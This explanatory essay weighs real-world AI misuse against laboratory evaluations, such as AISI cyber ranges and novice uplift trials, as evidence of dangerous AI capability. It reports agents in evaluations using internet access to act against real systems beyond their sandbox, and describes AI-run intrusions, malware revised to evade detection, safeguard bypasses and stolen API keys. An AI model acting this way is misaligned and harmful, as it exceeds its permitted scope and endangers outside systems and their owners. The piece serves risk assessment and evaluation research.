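# Real-world misuse and laboratory evaluations as evidence of dangerous AI capability

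## What capability means, and the two places to look for it

Misuse and capability evaluations both provide evidence of how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems are. Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group to do harm outside any test. Criminals have used AI models to steal company data and extort the owners, and spies have used them to get at diplomats' mail. A capability evaluation is a test, usually run before a model's release, of whether the model can perform tasks that matter for serious harm. Most of the evidence of both kinds concerns attacks on computer systems. Biology is a useful contrast because a plan still requires laboratory work before it can hurt anyone.

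If a criminal breaks into a company with a model's help, or a model passes a hacking test, what does that show about what AI could do, including without a human directing it? The answer depends on what "capability" means, and people use the word for at least three things that can differ widely.

### How evaluators test a model, and how misuse comes to light

Evaluators start from a harm they fear and choose a task that represents part of it. They cannot have a model attack a real bank, so they use a substitute, such as a set of hacking puzzles or a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute runs new models on one such range. The ecological validity of a result is the extent to which it holds in the real setting where the harm would occur.

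A language model by itself only returns text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory, passes its text to a computer as commands, and returns the results so that the model can take the next step. Evaluators then run the model on the task, usually many times, and score it on whether it finished or how many stages it completed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, divides automated testing into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Tests of agents (models that act over many steps with tools) need further care, because the design of the scaffold and of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs, raises its own problems. For that reason, a guidance document by NAAIMES (2026), a network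 of government AI institutes, leaves much of the subject to other guides.

Scoring takes judgment too. A run may fail because a tool crashed rather than because the model lacked the skill, and evaluators may want to exclude such runs. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks unaided, warns in its evaluation guide that excluding them can overstate a model's capabilities if some of the failures were genuine. The opposite error, understating capabilities, is more common in discussions of danger. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training for the task) or more computing. The elicitation gap is the difference between what anyone has seen a model do and what it would do with better elicitation.

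Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave on the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and account monitoring that developers use to stop harmful use. Testing with safeguards on measures what a customer could get out of the product, while testing with them off comes closer to measuring what the underlying model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends turning them off when the aim is to find the upper limit of the risk. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) points out that a model's refusal of one particular prompt gives incomplete information about its underlying capability, and that a single prompt may poorly reflect how people use models in practice.

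Evidence of misuse, unlike an evaluation, is not planned in advance. In a threat report, an AI developer, security firm or government publishes details of misuse it has found. A developer's investigation typically begins when monitoring flags an account. Investigators read what the user asked for and what the model did, look for connected accounts, and try to identify the user and their targets. The developer bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards, passes intelligence to authorities or other firms, and later publishes some of the cases. Some reports include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an address or file signature, that others can use to recognise the same attack.

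Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) follows this pattern. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that run from cyber attacks and fraud to biology, and Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. (An earlier report, of November 2025, dealt with the espionage campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002.)

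An evaluator knows how many times the model tried, but a threat report includes only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish, without the total number of attempts. For that reason, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, cannot be used to calculate attack-success rates. It also separates harm that has occurred from capability that researchers have only demonstrated.

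### Four quantities: A, T, T* and O

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a human or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The condition that matters most here is whether a person is helping. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish or, in some cases, what the model can accomplish itself. What a model can help someone do can differ from what it can do alone.

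A break-in at a company's network might have five stages: finding a way in, taking over an employee's account, reaching other machines, locating the customer database, and copying it out unnoticed. The numbers below are invented.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomous capability: what a model with its scaffold can achieve once started, with no human help | 3 |
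| T | Team capability: what one particular person and the model can achieve together | 2 |
| T* | The best that any person could achieve with the model | 5 |
| O | Observed misuse: what someone has found a misuser doing with the model | 1 |

Working alone in a replica of the network, the model gets through three stages, then stalls on a system it keeps misreading. A small-time thief using the same model through an ordinary chat window copies commands back and forth by hand, misunderstands the error messages, and could get no further than the second stage. A veteran intrusion specialist sees where the model goes wrong at the fourth stage, corrects it, and gets the data out. But the thief never tries the second stage. He finds a way in and sells it to someone else, and investigators see only that sale.

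If the investigators had instead caught a professional who helped the model get past its mistakes and reached the fourth stage, O would be 4, which is higher than A.

Some of the relations hold by definition. Whatever a misuser did with the model, that person was able to do with it, so O cannot exceed T for that person, provided that the account of the misuse is accurate. No particular person can do better than the best one, so T cannot exceed T*. Nor can A, because a person with the same scaffold could always start it and then leave it alone. But nothing in the definitions puts A and O in order, or A and T. (A single scale of stages is also a simplification, since models often manage hard things and fail at easier ones.)

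*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation. In those terms, A, T and T* are competences, which have to be inferred, while O and test scores are performances. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments with three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition gives an estimate of A and helps identify cases in which the person merely relays what the model would have produced anyway. The condition in which people use the model gives an estimate of T, though only for the sort of people who took part. No such experiment can measure T*, because it would need the best possible user, but researchers can raise the estimate by recruiting better users.

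Even a clean score needs interpreting. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability, contrasts scores that report average performance with scores that estimate mastery of a set of skills. An average can understate the danger when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, because the attacker needs only one success. A model that completes a break-in in three runs out of ten averages 30 per cent, but ten independent tries at that rate give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

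### Propensity and risk

A model's propensities are what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. For capability they take a standard curve from psychological testing, in which the probability of success at a task is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

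where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a (a positive number) the sharpness with which success depends on the gap between the two. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps.

A model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option pays the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so overcautious and reckless models both choose badly. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a curve that peaks over a middle band of suitable values. When they tried this on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The propensities they tested were mild, such as risk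 aversion and a preference for red over blue, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone can measure a tendency to attack computer networks in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance by obediently helping a malicious user. When a threat report describes a criminal directing a model to break into a company's network, the criminal supplied the intention. The break-in is evidence of what the model can do when a criminal directs it and of the failure of its safeguards, but it gives very little evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

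Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and neither follows from capability alone. Harm also requires an opportunity and either a person who wants to cause it or a model that tends towards it, and its consequences may be trivial or grave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore calls for capability tests to find hazards and propensity tests to judge how likely harm is. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that AI developers who follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice must also consider a model's affordances, such as how much human oversight it operates under.

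*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into parameters, such as how often someone attempts an attack and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Experts then estimate how each parameter would change with a model of a given capability. Some parameters would barely change. If nine attempts in ten succeeded before the model existed, the model can add little to the success rate, and if the number of attempts depends on how many people want to commit the crime, a more capable model may not change that number either.

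### Uplift, and the two bounds

We cannot tell from T how much of the work the model did. CSIS compares each actor's position to a partly built ladder, where expertise, money, infrastructure and access provide the existing rungs and AI adds some of the missing ones. A state hacking unit may use a model to get through all five stages of a break-in that it would have completed anyway.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available to them. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as a ratio. If H is what people achieve without the model, then in the notation used here

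$$U = \frac{T}{H}$$

Suppose that novices complete a task 10 per cent of the time with web search (H) and 45 per cent of the time with a model (T). Then U, which is T divided by H, is 4.5. If the model alone succeeds 30 per cent of the time (A), dividing T by the larger of H and A gives 1.5. Any value above 1 means that the person and the model do better together than either does alone. If H is zero, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has let someone do something they could not do before.

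A ratio does not show how large the compared risks are, so a rise from one in a million to five in a million has the same U as a rise from 10 to 50 per cent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead uses a difference, the risk with the model and its safeguards in place minus the risk without the model. To estimate each risk, it considers how much time the harmful project would take a novice and how many novices would be willing to spend that time. Anthropic uses "uplift" for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, in speed, scale and depth. An experiment can measure what happens without AI by using a control group, but a threat report has no control group, so investigators must estimate what the same criminal would have managed unaided. Their figure for uplift can be no more accurate than that estimate.

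The remaining terms are lower bound, a level that the true capability meets or exceeds, and upper bound, a level that it does not exceed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds. Completing a task shows that a model is able to do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have needed a better scaffold, more training or a different approach. No principled method exists for telling when elicitation has brought out a model's full capability.

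A bound also applies to a particular quantity. An accurately reported break-in sets a lower bound on T for the person who did it, and therefore on T*. It is harder to tell what the break-in implies about A. In the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated most of the attacks, while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, so the operations show what humans and AI achieved together.

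Cases of real-world misuse are used to support two opposing arguments. One is that misuse gives a lower bound on what AI can do, because most of the people who misuse it are unskilled and don't get as much out of a model as they could. The other is that misuse gives an upper bound on what AI could do alone, because the humans involved supply whatever the model lacks.

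## How closely tests and real attacks resemble the danger

Both arguments generalize from what happened in one setting, a test or a crime, to another. Two standards for judging that step are ecological validity, how far the result holds in the real setting, and internal validity, how well we know what caused the result.

A comparison of two models on the same simulated network, with the same scaffold and budget, has good internal validity. If one model consistently gets further, the difference between the models is the likely reason. But the simulated company has no employees to respond to the attack or call the police. A criminal who uses a model to break into a real company faces whatever defences it has, and people lose money or privacy as a result. The causes of a real break-in are much harder to separate, however. The criminal's experience, the model's skill and an administrator's forgotten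 password may all have contributed, and nobody can rerun the break-in without the model to compare.

### From exam questions to simulated networks

Tests vary a good deal in how closely they resemble real attacks. Knowledge questions are the cheapest and the least realistic. A model might answer expert-written questions on virology, for example, without anyone doing laboratory work. The experts who write the questions also know the technical terms and what to ask, which a novice with a failed experiment may not. Barnett and Thiergart would expect a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of security questions to score about the same on further questions from that set, but they point out that real attacks don't come from the set.

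In isolated hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. These puzzles still leave out most of a real attack. The solver knows that a weakness exists and can stop after one success, while a real intruder has to string together dozens of steps across many machines.

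Cyber ranges reproduce the sequence of steps in an attack, but usually without people defending the network. Trials in which volunteers carry out a task with or without a model include human error and, in biology, the physical work. But the volunteers are not criminals, and researchers must choose a task that is safe to teach them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers check whether performance on a safe substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about the dangerous task.

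Results from the more realistic tests also rest on fewer observations. AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks, but in May 2026 it had only two cyber ranges, and it ran the leading models about ten times on each.

One way to improve the cheaper tests is to base them on recorded attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, and data on past intrusions from Google's threat analysts and the security firm Mandiant. From these they drew up seven typical attack chains, including phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) and malware. They then used Mandiant's timelines of past breaches and a survey of experts to look for the bottlenecks in each chain, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an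 attacker.

The bottlenecks matter because a model that removes an expensive stage could open the attack to people who could not afford it before, while speeding up a cheap stage changes little. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their collection of attacks to the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and want to measure how much AI lowers the cost of those attacks. Their tests were 50 unpublished challenges from an outside firm, Pattern Labs. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the AI of the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale.

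Using recorded misuse in this way improves the choice of skills to test. It does much less to make each test realistic, since even a challenge based on a real bottleneck takes place in a closed environment. The record is also skewed toward tasks that the models of the day could help with, because those are what people tried. Many of the uses that Rodriguez and colleagues list are routine tasks, such as reading up on published vulnerabilities, writing scripts or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. Tests built on the record may therefore miss attacks that only a later model makes practical. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, which would reduce the problem, but the tests would still lag somewhat behind the attackers.

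*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a large language model's (LLM's) good benchmark score is some evidence, but not proof, that attackers will use it. Attackers prefer tools that work, but their choice also depends on whether the model cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill and gets past existing defences. Benchmarks also don't show who would use the model or whether it would let them do anything new.

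Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that keeps its own count, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing the emails was probably not what had limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

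The phishing figures don't fully support this argument, because a count of attacks does not show whether each attack became more convincing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools. But the distinction between what a model can do and what attackers gain from it is sound, and it would still hold if the puzzles were more realistic.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

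AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models could sustain an attack. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

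Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

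The range had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that a company would normally run. Its designers had arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain, so a way through was certain to exist. The models started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first, and they were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had been let in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

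The absence of alarms also affects how to interpret the success rates. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten will almost certainly get through if it can keep trying. It can keep trying in a range, because each run starts afresh, but on a watched network the first clumsy attempt may lead the defenders to close the way in. An attacker who gets only one try has a 30 per cent chance, and probably less, because the defenders are also working against that attempt.

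AISI's later range, Zero Energy, addressed some of these criticisms. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI spent five months building it with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

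In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with its twelfth run ending early because of an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

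Zero Energy still differed from a working company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range's machines had automated protection, but no security team monitored the range, and no person or AI responded to incidents. It had no real users and no cloud services, on which most organisations now rely. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as well as one of the operating system's security features because it worked badly in the simulation.

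An error in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no login details. This weakens the result as evidence about attacks from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it still failed. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

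Not all of the omissions make the test easier than reality. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. A company with old, unpatched machines and nobody watching them at night may be an easier target than Zero Energy, and the range's lack of a security team is realistic for such a company.

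Making a range more lifelike can be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because real attackers have it. In a few runs, agents used it to act against real systems, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened the controls (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The Zero Energy runs took place without internet access, which protected outsiders but also took away something an attacker would have used.

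Evaluators can also get a realistic target by testing an existing system with its owner's permission. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system that it had not built as a test. The models and staff found several weaknesses that nobody had planted, including a previously unknown one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Because engineers worked alongside the models, the exercise is evidence of what a team can do rather than of autonomous capability, and finding a weakness is only part of an attack.

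### People in the laboratory and at the keyboard

Tests in biology leave out the physical work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus but did not have to carry them out. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a real laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Their five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus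 from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use, and the list of supplies included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

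The other results suggest that AI helped. Among people with access to models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without, and they also did better on almost every intermediate step that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate reduction in success, no effect or a more than twofold increase, though an increase is more likely than not. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

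The trial is more realistic than a written test because it also measures how well people use a model, and a participant could get good advice and still fail. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a novice may not notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos, unlike text, show how to handle a dish of cells. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to them.

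The low completion rates limit what the main result can rule out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, though it could still have detected a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing such studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. In this trial, a fivefold uplift would have meant about a third of the AI group finishing, or some 25 people, but only 4 did.

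That conclusion covers novices with access to mid-2025 models, in a laboratory already equipped for them. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, so the trial left out several obstacles of a real attempt. But they also couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, as a determined person could. The conclusion doesn't cover experts. CSIS describes researchers who in 2026 used specialised models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 that worked. These researchers already had the skills and equipment that the novices lacked.

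Two studies by RAND, a US research institute, give an idea of how quickly a trial like this goes out of date, though they tested hacking, not biology. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants, half of whom had AI models, a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. On complete attacks, the benefit from AI was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical people. The models' safeguards were on, unlike in the biology trial, and half of the participants with AI met refusals.

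The trial's finding about the harder attacks held for only a few months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands itself, with models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking.

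The second study used a different model and ran it as an agent instead of through a chat window, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. It also included no novices. The researchers typed the prompts themselves and stepped in when a process hung. They also saw one model use progress that another had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. The findings do not transfer directly to biology. An agent could replace the participants in the hacking trial because all the work happened on a computer, but a person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory. A newer model might help that person a great deal or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the 2025 results.

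These later results weaken part of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument. They had objected that benchmarks concentrated on autonomous hacking when real attackers were asking chatbots for help with scripts. So they wrote 100 realistic questions asking for that kind of help, found that models usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and judged the risk moderate. None of the questions dealt with getting into a network or moving between machines. Tests of autonomous hacking were a better guide to the largely AI-run operations that Anthropic has since described than tests of a question-and-answer assistant.

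Their wider point has held up better. An agent that needs no expertise and costs a few dollars meets two of their conditions for adoption, low cost and ease of use. Another condition is the ability to get past defences, but neither the RAND challenges nor AISI's ranges included active defenders. AISI itself says its evidence does not show how these capabilities will translate to defended, real-world systems.

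### Real victims may be the wrong victims

A real attack can differ from the danger we fear just as a test can, even though nothing about it is simulated. If we fear the shutdown of an electricity grid, the theft of customer records from a small firm is only a proxy for it, and we have to ask how the two differ, as we would with a test.

Real attacks were often against weaker targets. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or soon will be able to. A wave of such attacks would do harm, but it would be little evidence that the same attackers could breach a bank with a good security team. Zero Energy may be a harder test than the real theft in terms of the target's defenses, although the thief had to deal with live users and the risk of arrest, which no range includes.

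Victims are also not a random sample of possible targets, and future victims may differ from past ones. Companies patch the weaknesses that attackers used, and they can use AI too. CSIS notes that systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't measure this help to defenders. Records of past break-ins also omit whatever defenders have gained since. Later victims could instead be easier to attack, if attackers turn to hospitals or water companies with older systems than earlier victims had. Other changes can also affect attacks. Phishing fell in 2023 when a supplier of free domains closed, which researchers would not have predicted by studying earlier phishing emails.

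The gap between the recorded case and the feared one is even wider in biology. Someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous may be misusing it with real intent to do harm, but they would still need materials, equipment and months of laboratory work to carry it out, and a log of the conversation contains none of that. Tests in which 153 volunteers worked on safe stand-in tasks in Massachusetts provide more realistic evidence about those practical steps.

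## How hard testers and attackers push the model

A result also depends on elicitation, the effort that went into getting it. Claude Code may have outdone RAND's volunteers partly because it could run commands itself, while the volunteers who had AI models worked through a chat window. Elicitation covers prompts, tools and scaffold, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Testers have more of some of these, and attackers have more of others.

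### Prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Testers and attackers usually prompt different versions of a model. Developers, and institutes that work with them, can test a model before its release and with its safeguards off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, as one way to make evaluations less likely to underestimate the worst risks. An attacker usually has the released model and must get around its refusals, which can take time and reduce the model's performance. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models' accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by as much as 92 per cent after users bypassed the safeguards.

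An attack that appears to beat a model's safeguards can also produce nothing usable. Riegler and colleagues used a group of small models to generate 225 attempts against each of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A judge model rated 40 per cent of the attempts on Claude as successful, often because it scored well-organised refusals as answers. One of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful instructions, whereas 45.8 per cent of all attempts on GPT-4o produced some. These judgments rest on one person's single reading, but three automated graders also rated GPT-4o's answers as more harmful. A test with safeguards off may therefore greatly overstate what an attacker would get from one model but be much more accurate for another.

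The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Riegler and colleagues cite work in which a single model passed between 20 and 80 per cent of 89 computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. In their own test, they put a very small model that runs on consumer hardware into a pipeline with hand-built tools for finding software flaws. The pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without those tools, the model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program, although it pointed to the right line of code for two.

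In that case, the people who built the pipeline had supplied most of the skill. Autonomous capability (A) is a property of a model and its scaffold together, so nine out of nine is a fair measure of A for that system but weak evidence of what the model would do in another. An attacker with a weak model and a good scaffold may therefore do better than a test of the weak model would suggest. Attackers can download open-source attack frameworks and keep improving a scaffold for as long as the model is in use, whereas testers who have to report before the release have only until then to improve theirs.

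Fine-tuning a model requires either its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, or a service that adjusts them for customers. The developer always has the weights, and an attacker has them if the developer published them or somebody stole them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that once an attacker has the weights, fine-tuning can easily remove the safeguards. Testers can work without safeguards, but this stops being an advantage over attackers once an open-weight model is released.

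### Attempts and computing budget

A model may fail a task because it ran out of inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in hacking. They gave models budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size, summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long for its context window, and allowed up to 999 answers per run on the five benchmarks outside hacking. Larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including hacking. They deliberately kept the methods simple, so their results are a lower bound on what more specialised elicitation could achieve.

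Models do much better on hacking tests when given a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises that length from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. The longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours in May 2026, so the higher figure is probably an extrapolation. Models solved some tasks, about 8 per cent of the total, only when given at least 10 million tokens.

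When a test's token budget is too small, the longest tasks are the first to be put out of a model's reach, because the tokens it needs grow with the time the task would take a person. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on its capability. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on two cyber ranges, found that multiplying the computing budget by the same factor brought a similar gain each time, with no plateau in the range tested.

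Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. According to AISI, models' hacking ability improved about 60 per cent faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Testers who keep the same budget to make results comparable will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last, and will also underestimate the speed of progress.

More computing does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that much larger token budgets barely improved one unnamed model's results on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the same puzzles rose with spending. The two results are compatible if the unnamed model could not make use of the extra tokens, but that is hard to check without knowing which model it was. On a medical benchmark, every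 model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model can't check advice on growing a virus without somebody doing the experiment. Large budgets may therefore matter less for biology than for hacking.

Real attackers get this kind of feedback from their targets, since a stolen password either works or it doesn't. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, which it calls GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and kept revising the malware until it went undetected. A model tested on a simulated network without defensive products gets no such feedback about detection. McFadyen and colleagues found that telling a model whether its answer was correct helped most on academic questions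 and software repairs, but they did not measure the effect for hacking, where the models always received that information.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest reading results at high budgets as evidence about well-resourced attackers and results at low budgets as evidence about poorer ones. But poorer attackers can also run models at high budgets if they charge the use to someone else's account. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen a victim's API key, a credential that bills model use to the key owner's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

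### What outsiders got out of models in 2025

In March 2025 Palisade Research tried to find out what testers were missing by letting outsiders draw out the models' abilities. It worked with the company Hack The Box to run two hacking competitions for teams with autonomous AI agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the results and the earlier underestimates that prompted the experiment. Meta had published success rates of 5 and 24 per cent on tests of two kinds of software flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, then reached 100 and 76 per cent with straightforward changes to the agent. On another set of puzzles, Palisade's researchers spent five weeks raising GPT-4o's success rate from the published 40 per cent to 92 per cent.

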